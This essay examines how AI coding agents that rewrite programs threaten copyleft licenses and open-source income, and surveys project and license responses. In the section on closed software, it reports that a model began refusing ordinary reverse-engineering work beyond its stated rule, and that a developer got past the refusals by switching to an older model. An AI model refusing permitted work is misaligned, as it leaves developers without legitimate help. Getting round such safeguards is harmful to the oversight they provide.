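Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, issued a public warning after running his own experiments with AI rewriting, according to *L'économie du logiciel est-elle morte ?*, an article on the French site LinuxFr. In Techdirt's *Can Agentic AI Coding Tools Finally End Copyright For Software*, the technology writer Glyn Moody argues that people value a program for what it does, but copyright protects only how it is written. Competitors could always write new code that did the same thing, as Stallman's GNU Project did with the Unix operating system, but that took many skilled programmers a long time. AI agents now do most of that work, so Moody concludes that copyright is irrelevant to software, whether open or closed.

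Moody thinks companies could still sell support and a promise to take legal responsibility for their code. Volunteers have nothing similar to sell, and they could no longer make anyone share improvements.

One of Moody's readers objected that somebody still has to tell the agent what to build, and that programmers are bad at writing specifications. An agent could replace `cat`, a tiny Unix tool that prints files, but probably not a mail server, because the published rules for email contain gaps and contradictions. The objection is a good one for programs whose behavior nobody has written down, but many open-source projects publish a test suite, which is a specification a machine can check. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, gives two examples from early 2026. Anthropic used existing tests to guide an agent that built a C compiler in a few weeks, and Cloudflare did the same to clone Next.js,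 a popular web framework. Maintainers who test and document their projects well therefore make them easier to clone.

The Malus website advertised "Clean Room as a Service", in which AI robots would recreate any open-source project and give the customer "legally distinct code" with no attribution and no copyleft. Meeker writes in *Malus* that she had never had so many people send her the same link. She concluded that the site was fake, partly because she thought no real company would be foolish enough to call its product "legally distinct".

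Malus was hard to recognize as satire because it exaggerated so little. Blanchard's chardet rewrite and the agent that Hu and colleagues tested had already come close to what it promised. The site also claimed that companies spend millions on tools that scan their products for open-source code, and Meeker agrees.

### Was copyleft already in decline?

Meeker argues that developers had been abandoning copyleft for two decades before AI code generation, so she doesn't think AI is killing it. In the 1990s, she says, large companies would share their improvements only if the GPL forced them to. They later learned that maintaining common infrastructure together was cheaper, and more and more projects chose permissive licenses. Copyright holders also rarely sue over the GPL, and on this account AI removes a threat that had already mostly stopped mattering.

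This seems right about large technology companies, which have good reasons to cooperate on Linux. It is less reassuring about companies that don't want to cooperate. Meeker accepts that a great deal of noncompliance remains, and the nonprofit suing Vizio went to court because not every manufacturer sees a reason to cooperate.

Developers chose permissive licenses at a time when taking over someone's project required real work. The blogger jmmv preferred these licenses for years and assumed that anyone building a rival version would have to spend time understanding the code. An agent can now add features to a copy so quickly that users may leave the original, so jmmv is considering the Affero GPL, which would require a rival to publish its changes. But it wouldn't stop a rival from having an agent write a replacement instead.

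In *AI And The Ship of Theseus* (2026), open-source developer Armin Ronacher welcomes how easy it has become to rewrite code. Ronacher thinks society benefits when people share with as little license enforcement as possible, and that the GPL gets in the way. Ronacher had wanted chardet under a different license for years and had started replacing readline, a GPL library for editing typed commands. Abandoned closed-source programs might also be rewritten as open source, which would help users who depend on software that its owner no longer sells or repairs.

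But someone who can turn a GPL program into an MIT program can also turn it into a closed-source one, and Ronacher doesn't predict which will happen more often. People also tend to like reimplementation less when the software is their own. Ronacher points out that Vercel, the company behind Next.js, happily reimplemented the command-line program bash but was visibly upset when someone reimplemented Next.js.

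The Next.js example also counts against Meeker's claim that nobody would bother to re-engineer permissively licensed software. Cloudflare could already have copied Next.js under its MIT license, but re-engineered it because it wanted a version that ran more easily on its own cloud service. Easy rewriting therefore threatens a company's control over its project even when the license imposes almost no conditions.

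### ArtCraft and closed software

In October 2026 Brandon Thomas, who runs the company ArtCraft, announced open-source replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, Illustrator and Premiere. He built them with Claude Opus 5.5 and released them under the MIT and Apache licenses. ArtCraft has since added programs for documents, spreadsheets, presentations and computer-aided design. In Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening*, Moody presents these replacements as proof that cheap rewriting makes copyright irrelevant for commercial software too.

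The programs work, but not yet well enough to prove that. Thomas promoted them with a projection of roughly full parity within a month, then told the forum Hacker News that they were "not anywhere close to ready", according to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026). The project's roadmap rated it 45% ready for real work, with 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours remaining. That would take one agent three to six months of working around the clock, while ten agents could finish in under three weeks if the work could be split among them and none had to wait for a person to test the results.

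Testing a rewrite may well take longer than coding it. *ArtCraft review* (Popular AI, 2026) found that PhotoCraft, the Photoshop clone, handled basic and moderate editing, and that VectorCraft, the Illustrator clone, was good enough for ordinary drawings. Demanding work exposed lag, missing behavior and trouble with Photoshop's file format. The After Effects and InDesign clones had many familiar commands but broke down on core professional tasks. ArtCraft's developers had earlier emphasized how many Photoshop features they had implemented, but their estimate dropped sharply once they measured readiness for real work instead. A designer whose clients send complicated Photoshop files needs them to open correctly every time, which a long list of features doesn't guarantee.

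Closed programs are harder to copy because an agent has no source code to read, but it can still learn a lot from the finished product. Rick Brewster, who wrote the image editor Paint.NET, said that Claude worked out the formulas behind the built-in effects in Direct2D, Microsoft's graphics library. He added that Claude needed a lot of supervision and made some really bad design decisions (quoted in Willison, 2026). A tool called REA, for "Reverse Engineer Anything", now gives agents ready-made ways to inspect programs without their source.

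The lack of source code also makes it harder for Adobe to prove copying. Adobe might still object to similar screens and menus, and Moody expects lawsuits over familiar interfaces.

AI companies can restrict this work themselves. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* that Anthropic added two sentences to the instructions for Claude Code, its programming tool, to steer Opus 5.5 away from recreating specific games. Anthropic's Addy Osmani said company policy prohibits using Claude to infringe intellectual property. Users reported that Opus 5.5 had begun refusing reverse engineering in general, but Anthropic confirmed only the rule about games. One developer, who was checking his own software, got around the refusals by switching to Opus 4.8.

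Days later, Anthropic loosened the rule after developers complained that it blocked legitimate projects. Claude would now offer an original game in the same genre when asked for a copy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*. Such a rule can prevent copying that copyright law might allow, but it only stops people who need that company's model. Moody expects tighter limits to push users toward open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones.

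### When is rewriting cheaper than complying?

A company that wants to avoid a license has to write a substitute, test it, and maintain it for as long as it's in use. A rational company does this only if all that work costs less than complying with the license.

The figures below are invented. They cover five years and include only the company's spending beyond the cost of using the original. The small library is under the LGPL, and complying costs $50,000 for legal review, record-keeping and the engineering that lets customers swap in their own version of it. The kernel is under the GPL, and complying means publishing changes that the company would pay $10 million to keep secret.

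| Cost over five years | Small library, by hand | Small library, with AI | Kernel, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | $60,000 | $1,000 | $5 million |
| Testing and review | $20,000 | $6,000 | $30 million |
| Upkeep | $40,000 | $10,000 | $40 million |
| Security fixes | $15,000 | $8,000 | $25 million |
| Compatibility | $15,000 | $5,000 | $50 million |
| **Total for the substitute** | **$150,000** | **$30,000** | **$150 million** |
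| **Following the license** | **$50,000** | **$50,000** | **$10 million** |

AI makes writing the library 60 times cheaper but the whole substitute only five times cheaper, because most of the remaining cost comes after the first version. That is still enough to change the company's decision about the library, but not about the kernel. Even if an agent wrote all the kernel code for free, the substitute would still cost $145 million. The company would need drivers for a huge range of hardware, and it would have to find and fix security flaws without the thousands of outsiders who look for them in Linux.

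Meeker similarly argues that a company that rewrote the Linux kernel would effectively have a private fork, its own separately maintained version of the project. She cites a Linux Foundation estimate that a private fork takes an average of 5,160 hours of labor per release cycle, or $258,000. A rewrite also makes recruiting harder, she argues, because nobody outside the company knows the code. NetBSD and similar systems have long offered whole kernels under permissive licenses, yet most companies still choose Linux, which suggests that its license was never a large part of their decision.

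Her argument is weaker for small libraries. The Linux Foundation's average doesn't apply to a few thousand lines that rarely change, and agents can do some of the upkeep. More importantly, companies can share a rewrite. If ten of them split the cost of the $30,000 library, each would pay $3,000. If one then published it under the MIT license, everyone else could avoid the LGPL for little more than the cost of switching.

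Many companies also behave as if compliance were much harder than it is. *AI Clones and the Explosion of Libre Software* (eordano, 2026) notes that some organizations ban every license in the GPL family, including the fairly mild LGPL. An engineer at such a company can't use the code even by complying with its license, and asking the legal department for an exception could take longer than having an agent write a replacement.

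Legal uncertainty raises the expected cost of rewriting. Suppose the company thinks there is a 5% chance that a court will find its rewritten library infringing, and that this would cost $500,000. That adds $25,000 to the expected cost, for a total of $55,000, which makes following the LGPL cheaper again. Much of copyleft's remaining force on small libraries may therefore come from the lack of a court ruling on AI rewrites. Ronacher expects few of these disputes to reach a court, because both sides will be afraid of setting a precedent.

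The cost of a rewrite also limits what an author can charge for an exception to copyleft. When replacing a GPL library cost $150,000, the library's owner might have sold a closed-source license for $100,000. If replacing it costs $30,000, few customers will pay much more than that for a license. Meeker accepts that this kind of dual licensing is in real danger, but says it had already become rare. Most companies built around open source now give away a permissively licensed core and sell extra features or hosting.

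### Income can fall while the license holds

Tailwind CSS is an MIT-licensed toolkit for styling web pages. Its downloads kept rising, but its creator reported in 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue was down close to 80%. Developers who let an agent write their Tailwind code have little reason to visit the website, where they might have discovered the company's paid products. These losses have nothing to do with anyone getting around the license.

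Chardet is the opposite case, because Pilgrim lost the license but wasn't selling anything. A business that depends on dual licensing can lose both the license and its sales. The two losses need different remedies. Stricter copyleft would not bring anyone back to Tailwind's documentation. Modified versions of a program could still be closed even if its maintainers were paid.

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of the income problem. In the model, a developer pays to build a package without knowing how good it will turn out, then publishes it if the expected reward covers the fixed cost of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. The reward may be money, reputation or job offers, but it comes only from users who deal with the project directly. Users choose a package and then decide whether to use it directly or through an AI agent.

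The share of users who choose the agent, v, depends on how productive the agent is:

v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

Here ζ (zeta) is the productivity of using a package through an agent, compared with 1 for using it directly, and θ (theta) measures how readily users switch. The researchers mostly set θ at 3. Half the users then choose the agent when it is as productive as direct use, and 70% do when it is about a third more productive. In the second case, only 30% of users still interact with the maintainers, so the average reward per user falls by 70%.

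AI also helps developers, because they build new packages out of old ones. At 70% adoption, it cuts the cost of development by about 12%. That saving could make up for a fall of about 11% in the reward per user, but not a fall of 70%, so developers leave. The rest then have fewer packages to build on, which makes development more expensive for them. With the researchers' preferred values, their formulas give 70% fewer published packages in the long run and users who are about 36% worse off, even though each remaining package is easier to use.

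In the model, development and quality would both rise if only developers used AI and everyone else still dealt with projects directly. All the damage comes from people who use the software through AI and have no contact with its maintainers. Keeping development at its old level with 70% adoption would require either that 84% of maintainers' income come from sources unrelated to how people use the software, such as grants and corporate contracts, or that each AI user bring in 84% as much as a direct user. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to use, as Spotify does with musicians.

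The title overstates the result. The researchers assume that users who rely on agents bring maintainers nothing, and the collapse follows largely from that assumption. The assumption may be roughly true of Tailwind, though a 40% fall in visits doesn't by itself explain an 80% fall in revenue. It is much less true of projects whose maintainers have salaries. Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimate that organizations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' work. They also acknowledge that their model leaves out the enterprise software business and treats packages as alike except in quality. One important parameter, how easily users substitute one package for another, comes from a study of video games.

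The model also holds the effort of publishing and maintaining a package fixed, although agents can write documentation and fix bugs. If that effort fell by 70% along with the reward, the same formulas would leave the number of published packages unchanged and users about as well off as before. The effort could also rise. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that 20% of the security reports it received in 2025 were AI-generated junk that volunteers had to spend hours checking. The model's prediction depends heavily on whether the effort rises or falls, and nobody seems to have measured this well.

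Sean O'Brien, who founded the Yale Privacy Lab, worries about contributions to open source as well as income. When a model reproduces a fragment of open-source code without naming its author or license, the next developer doesn't know whom to credit or where to send a fix. Slashdot's *Does Generative AI Threaten the Open Source Ecosystem?* quotes O'Brien calling this "license amnesia" and warning that people could end up drawing on the shared stock of code without ever replenishing it.

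Copying code doesn't use it up, so the supply of open-source code can decline only if people stop maintaining it and adding to it. One Slashdot reader argued that they won't stop, because anyone who finds a bug in a program they use still has a reason to send a patch, and people who copied snippets never contributed much. But people only send patches for bugs they notice, and someone whose AI agent works around a bug may never know it exists.

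Scott Logic's post extends this worry to new projects. Developers created the web frameworks Vue and Svelte because existing tools annoyed them, but an agent will keep working with a badly designed library. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer known as antirez, is more optimistic. He expects AI to make volunteers far more productive, so that they could get ten times as much done in four spare hours at a weekend. He is probably right about people who already want to build something, but it is less clear how many people will want to once agents deal with the annoying tools for them.

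## How are projects and license drafters responding?

None of the responses so far would stop someone who carefully rewrites a program to do the same thing without copying its code. Some open-source projects are moving to stricter licenses, which help against people who copy code or disguise it badly. Others restrict AI-written contributions, which protects a project's own copyright but doesn't affect what outsiders do with its code. Academics have drafted terms that cover AI training, but in the US these will work only if courts decide that training needs permission.

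### Asahi Linux moves to the GPL

The Asahi Linux project makes Linux run on Macs with Apple's own chips. For years it put most of its code under the MIT license so that other operating systems could reuse it, including the BSDs, a family of free systems that also use permissive licenses. In November 2026 it announced in its progress report 7.3 that it was moving all its repositories to the GPL, version 2 or later.

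Slashdot quotes the developers' reasons, which were only partly about AI. They had learned of several attempts to replace the project and make money from Linux on Apple hardware. In the worst cases, people took unfinished features from developers' personal repositories and published them without credit, or had a language model rewrite them to hide where they came from. The developers also blamed AI labs' demand for training data, and compared the situation to the 1990s, when they say technology companies treated permissively licensed projects as free resources.

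They complained that the MIT license "explicitly allows this". The license does not allow the copying without credit, because it requires copies to keep its notices. But the project's own practices had made the notice less useful. Asahi Linux's *Copyright policy*, written when the project still preferred permissive licenses, tells contributors not to name authors in source files and to credit "The Asahi Linux Contributors" where a notice is necessary.

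The switch is legally simple because the MIT license lets anyone include the code in a GPL work. Contributors keep their copyright, but the project doesn't need everyone's consent. It can't withdraw the old permission, so a rival can still build a closed product on the last MIT version. That version will quickly become outdated because Apple keeps releasing new chips. Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (2026) reports that graphics support for the M3 chip is incomplete and that some M4 and M5 machines can so far reach only a text console. Most of the work a rival would want on those machines will therefore be released under the GPL.

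The GPL's protection depends on what a rival does with the code. Suppose an Asahi driver wakes a Mac's trackpad by writing a certain value to a hardware register (a storage location that controls a device), waiting 20 milliseconds and writing another value. A company that ships the driver in its own product must now offer customers the source. If the company first has a model rename the variables and reorder the functions, the result is probably still a derivative work covered by the GPL. But if an agent notes the two values and the delay, then writes a new driver around them, the company has taken only facts, so neither the GPL nor the MIT license would bind it.

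This is a bigger problem for Asahi than for most projects, because much of its drivers' value lies in knowledge of hardware that Apple doesn't document. But Asahi itself depends on the rule that lets other people take that knowledge. Its copyright policy treats register names as unprotected and anything learned by probing the hardware as safe to use. It also aims for code "effectively equivalent to what a clean-room approach would produce" without requiring a full clean room, which is very close to Blanchard's defence of chardet.

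Still, the developers complained of code that people had copied outright or "lazily rewritten", and the GPL helps against that. The license lets a rival charge money as long as the rival provides the source. The Linux news site It's FOSS, in an article that Slashdot summarizes, argues that copying will be easier to spot if a product's source has to be public. That may work on companies that follow the license, but someone hiding the origin of stolen code is unlikely to publish it.

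The clearest losers are people who were following the old license. OpenBSD, one of the BSDs, relies on Asahi's m1n1, a program that starts the Mac and hands over to the operating system. The OpenBSD Handbook's *m1n1-1.5.2* (2026) shows that OpenBSD was still packaging m1n1 in September. Asahi Linux credits Mark Kettenis, an OpenBSD developer, with several of m1n1's drivers. OpenBSD can probably keep shipping m1n1 as a separate program with its source, but it can't copy new GPL code into its kernel without putting the result under the GPL. Asahi used to recommend offering its Linux drivers under the MIT license as well, so that developers of other systems could port them. Without the MIT option, BSD developers need the authors' permission or have to write their own drivers from the same hardware facts.

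Linuxiac compares the move to one by Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux. Wine switched from the MIT license to the LGPL in 2002 over similar worries about closed versions. At the time, a company that disliked the new terms had to maintain the old code itself or pay people to write a replacement, but an AI agent now makes both cheaper.

### Bans on AI contributions

Asahi Linux also prohibits AI-written contributions. Contributors who use language models, which its policy calls "Slop Generators", get one warning, then a permanent ban. The policy lists several objections, including the resources that models consume. Its legal argument is that models tend to repeat their training data, especially on very specific problems. The board fears that this data includes confidential Apple documents, and that Asahi could not afford to defend itself in a US court.

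Asahi's policy calls infringement "highly likely", but measurements of copying in ordinary use don't support that. Models mostly memorize code that appears many times in their training data, and a leaked Apple document probably wouldn't appear often. Still, a mistake would be unusually damaging for Asahi, because its whole defence against Apple is that its developers never used such material. Contributors can't vouch for what a model was trained on the way they can for what they have read themselves.

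The ban also supports the move to the GPL. Code that a model wrote unaided probably has no copyright owner in the US, so nobody could enforce the GPL on a driver made mostly of such code. A project that wants to rely on copyleft has good reason to keep its code mostly human-written.

Rules against AI-generated code are hard to enforce. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, found an early example in Shoelace, a set of web page components. Its maintainer asked contributors not to submit generated code, even if they had edited it, but acknowledged that there was no reasonable way to enforce this.

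Xiao and colleagues filtered more than 200,000 GitHub repositories down to 14,785 active projects in February 2024, then searched their code comments, documentation and commit messages for mentions of ChatGPT or Copilot. After checking the results by hand, they had 1,292 mentions of using or regulating these tools, from 156 projects, or about 1% of the total. One project accounted for 1,000 of the mentions because its developers kept pasting Copilot's descriptions of their changes into the commit log. Actual use was surely more common, since most developers had no duty to report it.

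Twelve projects had 13 documents with rules or advice about AI. Six of the documents prohibited some use of it, four restricted it or urged caution, and three encouraged it. Projects that banned generated code were often worried about licensing. The testing library jqwik, for example, banned Copilot because nobody had clarified the copyright consequences of training on public code. Xiao and colleagues also surveyed developers about such rules, but only eight replied, five of whom thought projects needed them.

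Some maintainers ban AI because they expect bad code, but a study by Xiao and colleagues gives that expectation little support. The researchers measured the share of changed lines that developers changed again within 14 days, which can be a sign of hasty work, and compared the years before and after each project's first mention of AI. Of 151 projects, the share rose significantly in 33 and fell significantly in 87. However, a project's first mention of AI is a rough guide to when its developers started using it. The tools of that period also mostly wrote single functions or smaller pieces, so the results are weak evidence about agents that write whole programs.

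### The Linux kernel's rules

The Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted code but makes a person responsible for it. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the policy grew out of a meeting of maintainers in late 2025 and came out with Linux 7.0. It relies on a rule, much older than coding models, that everyone who submits a change must add a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that they have the right to contribute the code under the project's license. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document prohibits AI agents from adding this line. The submitter must review all the generated code, make sure it is compatible with the kernel's license and take full responsibility for it.

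This makes it clear who is to blame if the code turns out to infringe, but it doesn't make infringement much less likely. Reviewers can check whether a driver works, but few could recognize 30 lines from somebody else's driver, and the model's output usually doesn't identify the source.

Contributors should also disclose their use of AI with an "Assisted-by" tag. The tag originally named the model, but in July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). He objected that naming models "provides free advertising to proprietary software companies" and adds little useful information. The current policy uses the shorter form. Corbet, who handles the kernel's documentation, noted during the discussion that at least one maintainer was removing the tags.

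The Linux kernel's separate *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* calls for more detail, including the prompts and which parts of the contribution they affected. It focuses on saving reviewers' time, but the same details would help show who wrote what in a copyright case. A tag alone wouldn't help much, because it doesn't show whether a model wrote the change or only fixed a single loop.

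Individual maintainers can be stricter. In August 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman announced that he would no longer accept AI-generated or AI-assisted changes to `drivers/staging`, the area for drivers that don't yet meet the kernel's standards. The only exception is security fixes that the contributor has tested on the actual hardware.

These rules cover contributions to the kernel, but Brauner had also worried about what someone could take out of it. In March 2026, a few days after the new chardet appeared, he asked the kernel mailing list whether the Linux Foundation or the kernel's technical advisory board was following such cases (*LLM based rewrites*, Brauner 2026). He wrote that he wanted reassurance that somebody was paying attention, not a legal analysis.

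Most of the reassurance he got was practical. Dave Hansen (2026) argued, much as Meeker did, that anyone who released a rewritten kernel would start with a gigantic codebase and "effectively zero people to work on it". James Bottomley (2026) thought that asking a model to rewrite code it has been shown would fail the US legal tests. It would be safer for one model to describe only the program's interface and a separate model to reimplement the program from that description. Bottomley expected this to work for small programs but to cost far too much for the kernel.

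Another developer, David Alan Gilbert (2026), pointed out that the second model may already have seen the code in training, and for Linux it almost certainly has. Bottomley is also stricter than the law seems to be, since the law doesn't require a clean room. The cost of running models keeps falling, so expense is a poor long-term defence. Hansen's argument is stronger because it would still apply if the rewrite cost nothing.

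### Withholding tests or closing the source

AI agents used Next.js's published tests as a guide when cloning it. Maintainers who want to make rewriting harder can stop publishing their tests. Without them, an agent can produce software that looks finished but fails in rare cases that the original developers spent years discovering.

A project can probably keep its tests private and remain open source, because the Open Source Definition's requirement to provide source code doesn't clearly cover tests. SQLite, a database engine used in most phones, was doing this long before coding agents existed. Its code is in the public domain, but its developers keep their most demanding test suite, TH3, proprietary and license it to customers.

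SQLite can manage with private tests because its developers write nearly all the code themselves and generally don't accept outside contributions. In a project that depends on volunteers, contributors would have to wait for a maintainer to run the tests on their changes. Users would keep the legal right to modify the program but would be less able to do so in practice, because they would find it harder to tell whether they had broken something.

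The protection is also limited, since anyone can run the original. An agent replacing an image library can run the original library on 100,000 images and use the outputs as tests. These tests won't cover every rare case, but an agent that can read the source can look for unusual branches and design inputs that reach them. Published documentation also helps, since the models that Ding and colleagues tested rebuilt many projects from written specifications.

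Closing the source would keep agents from using the code as a guide, but it would also give up everything the license was supposed to protect. It wouldn't affect versions that are already public, and agents could still study the finished program. A company that sells its software might still find it worthwhile to slow agents down, but a volunteer who chose copyleft so that everyone could change the program would gain nothing.

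### Licenses that cover training

A project could change its license to prohibit AI training. That license wouldn't be open source, because it would exclude a field of endeavor. It also wouldn't restrict training that counts as fair use.

The Contextual Copyleft AI License, or CCAI, would allow developers to train generative models on the code it covers, provided they disclose each model's architecture and training data. Academics proposed the license in the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology*, and Antipov (2026) described it that June in *Хватит халявы* (roughly, "Enough Freeloading"). The proposal treats the model as a derivative work of the code, so the code's obligations pass to the model. Its drafters also want to discourage open-washing, in which a company publishes weights and calls the model open while keeping the data and training methods secret.

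The CCAI's proponents accept that the license can only work if training isn't fair use. If it isn't, the CCAI could be stronger than its theory about derivative works suggests, because training involves copying the code, and a copyright holder can attach conditions to permission for those copies whether or not the finished model is a derivative work. Authors who use the GPL can't make this argument, because the GPL permits private copying.

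In the EU, the license might work without a change in the law. A project could reserve its rights under the data-mining exception in machine-readable form and offer the CCAI as the way to get permission. A paragraph in a license file might not count as a reservation, so the project would probably need a separate machine-readable signal.

Even where the terms are binding, they may not lead to many open models. Suppose a web server under the CCAI is one of a million programs in a company's training data. The company can either publish the whole dataset or delete the web server. It would lose almost nothing by deleting the server, while publishing the dataset may be illegal because much of it belongs to other people. Unless a large share of important code carried the license, AI companies would leave that code out. Authors who only want to keep their code out of training sets might be happy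 with this, but the drafters wanted open models. Authors would also struggle to prove that a company had used their code, since most companies keep their training data secret.

The CCAI's status as open source is less clear than that of an outright ban. The Open Source Definition allows copyleft, and the OSI has approved even the Affero GPL. But the OSI has refused to accept the Server Side Public License, under which a company that offers a program as a service must also release the other software it uses to run that service. The CCAI resembles that license more than the Affero GPL, since using one program would require a company to disclose a huge amount of unrelated material. A version that required disclosure of only the model's own code and weights would have a better chance of qualifying.

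Existing projects would have difficulty adopting it anyway. The GPL doesn't allow anyone to add further restrictions, so a project that includes other people's GPL code would need their consent.

Disclosure also creates a safety risk, because people can use an open model to write phishing emails as well as to check software for flaws. The drafters argue that regulation should deal with dangerous uses, as the EU's ban on manipulative AI does, while the license deals with transparency. This keeps restrictions on use out of the license, as the Open Source Definition requires, but it doesn't address people who ignore the regulation.

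The CCAI also does little about rewriting, because an agent can download a library and read it while writing a replacement, even if its model never trained on that library.

### Reproducible builds instead of copyleft

Hatta would make reproducible builds, rather than share-alike duties, the main safeguard. In ordinary software, a build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets a program that is identical down to the last bit. Debian and several other Linux systems have worked on this for years, because publishing source code doesn't protect users if someone has tampered with the computer that compiles it.

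Hatta argues that copyleft always depended on a reliable link between source code and the program people run, and that this link was its real core. AI models break the link. Even if a company releases its training code, outsiders can't check that the code and the claimed data produced the published weights. Hatta therefore sets out seven requirements, written with future systems that improve themselves in mind:

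| Requirement | What the developer would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Complete inputs | Publish the exact training data, code, settings and starting point, and describe the tools and hardware | The developer may have no right to publish the data |
| Deterministic training | Set up training so that the same inputs give the same weights, or stay within a declared tolerance | Large training runs spread over many machines |
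| Known tools and hardware | Tie the build to particular hardware, or supply software that removes the differences | Results can change between chips and software versions |
| Outside checks | Let independent bodies retrain or rerun the model and publish the results | Somebody has to pay for it |
| A log of self-modification | Keep a signed record of every change the system makes to itself | The log must include all the data that the system generates for its own use |
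| Recursive verifiability | Ensure that every such change leaves the system reproducible | Nobody knows how to do this |
| Affordable checking | Start with small models and allow checks on parts of a training run | The largest models would be exempt in practice |

There has been progress on the technical part. Hatta cites researchers who exactly reproduced seven smaller models by controlling their random choices and replacing unpredictable software. Outputs can also vary when a finished model runs. A server handles requests in groups, and the size of the group can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding. The company Thinking Machines Lab fixed this and got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of one model, with a slowdown of about 62%. Another team later cut the slowdown to about 34%.

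Hatta concedes that full reproducibility is unrealistic for the largest models at 2026 prices. The requirements could also favor big companies, which can afford to comply more easily than universities can. Hatta proposes scaling the duties to the size of the model and having a neutral consortium check compliance.

A more basic problem is that reproducibility doesn't oblige anyone to share. The GPL works because a company that breaks it loses permission to copy the code, whereas a company that refuses to make its model reproducible loses nothing unless a law or a customer demands it. Hatta suggests that governments should require at least the first four items for AI in areas such as public procurement, defence and safety-critical medicine. That could work, but it would be regulation, which authors can't impose through their own code. Hatta also floats a copyleft-like duty on AI-generated data,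 but such data may have no copyright owner to impose it.

Reproducible builds would not have helped Pilgrim either. Even if anyone could compile chardet 7 and get an identical file, it would still be under a permissive license. The proposal offers a way to check where a model came from, but only if the developer releases the training data.

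## What does the Open Source AI Definition require?

Under the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), a developer who calls an AI system open source must release its weights, the code that trains and runs it, and a description of its training data detailed enough for someone else to build a similar system. The developer doesn't have to release the data itself. Hatta's reproducible builds would need more than this, but many well-known downloadable models still don't meet the definition. OSI released version 1.0 in October 2024 and doesn't appear to have published a draft revision since.

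### What counts as a model's source code?

The Open Source Definition requires source code in the preferred form for modification. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody had a clear idea what that form was for a trained model when the Initiative began working on AI.

The OSAID treats three things together as the preferred form for modifying a model: the code, the parameters (the weights and any other settings), and a description of the training data, which OSI calls data information. OSI decided that no single part of a model serves as its source code. This approach applies only to machine learning, because OSI considers other kinds of AI close enough to ordinary software not to need it.

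### The freedoms, the code and the weights

The Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone be able to use, study, modify and share an AI system, four freedoms that the Open Source Initiative carried over from free software. Studying the system includes inspecting its components, and modifying it includes changing its output.

The developer must release the complete source code for training and running the system, under an OSI-approved license such as MIT. This includes the programs that filtered the data, the training settings and the model's architecture. The OSAID is stricter here than the Open Source Definition, which lets an open-source program depend on a proprietary compiler. OSI's reason is that programming languages are standardized, so another compiler will usually work, but no standard program exists for training a model.

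The parameters must be available on "OSI-approved terms". OSI avoided the word "license" because nobody knows yet whether copyright covers weights. If it doesn't, the weights may be free for anyone to use without a license, but OSI still wants the developer to state explicitly that they are. The OSAID mentions checkpoints, copies of the weights from earlier in training, only as an example of what a developer might include.

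All these terms may be copyleft. If a company releases a file of weights and calls it "Open Source weights", it must still provide the training code and the data information.

### Data information

The data information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe where all the training data came from, what it covers, and how they obtained, selected, labeled, processed and filtered it. They must also list any training data that other people can get and explain where to find it.

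Suppose a company trains a model to summarize medical notes. OSI divides training data into four classes, and the company uses some of each:

| Class of data | Example | What the company must add to the description |
|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | Encyclopedia articles under an open license | A list of the data and where to get it |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Health advice on news sites | A list of the data and where to get it |
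| Obtainable: a third party supplies it, perhaps for a fee | A publisher's archive of medical journals | A list of the data and where to get it, even if it costs money |
| Unshareable: the company can't pass it on, for a reason it can explain | A hospital's patient records | Nothing, but another hospital should be able to build a dataset with the same structure from its own records |

OSI's FAQ and the OSAID differ on the first row. The FAQ says developers must share open data, but the OSAID only requires them to list it. A company that links to the encyclopedia therefore probably complies, even though its links may stop working. OSI acknowledges this problem for public data and hopes that "different communities" will develop standards for handling it.

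The OSAID doesn't define "substantially equivalent" either. A model trained on a second hospital's records might have the same overall accuracy as the original but make different mistakes. OSI's hospital example suggests that this would be close enough. An earlier draft was clearer, because it let the skilled person use "the same or similar data". OSI's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, which defended that draft, gave the example of a model trained on posts that a company had licensed directly from Reddit. If another developer could get an equivalent result with Reddit posts from a public web archive, the company's model would qualify.

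Version 1.0 dropped the phrase about similar data but became stricter about how the training data must be described. The first release candidate of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* required a "detailed" description, and the final text requires a "complete" one. Neither version limits the cost of rebuilding, so a model can qualify even if few people could afford to build its equivalent.

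OSI accepts a description of the training data in place of the data itself, mainly because the law often lets a developer train on data but not redistribute it. Some training methods also never assemble a dataset. In federated learning, for example, a model learns from records that stay on many separate machines. The main dispute about the definition is whether these reasons justify leaving the data out.

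### OLMo, Phi-2 and BLOOM

In 2024, OSI asked volunteers to check drafts of the definition against 13 AI systems whose developers called them open. Three of these systems show how the requirements work in practice.

OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, passed. The institute had published the model's code and weights, as well as its training dataset, Dolma, which the OSAID does not require. OSI warned that sharing Dolma might be legally risky, since a copyright dispute had forced a similar dataset, the Pile, offline. If Dolma were also taken offline, OLMo could still be open source under the OSAID, as long as the description of the data was good enough.

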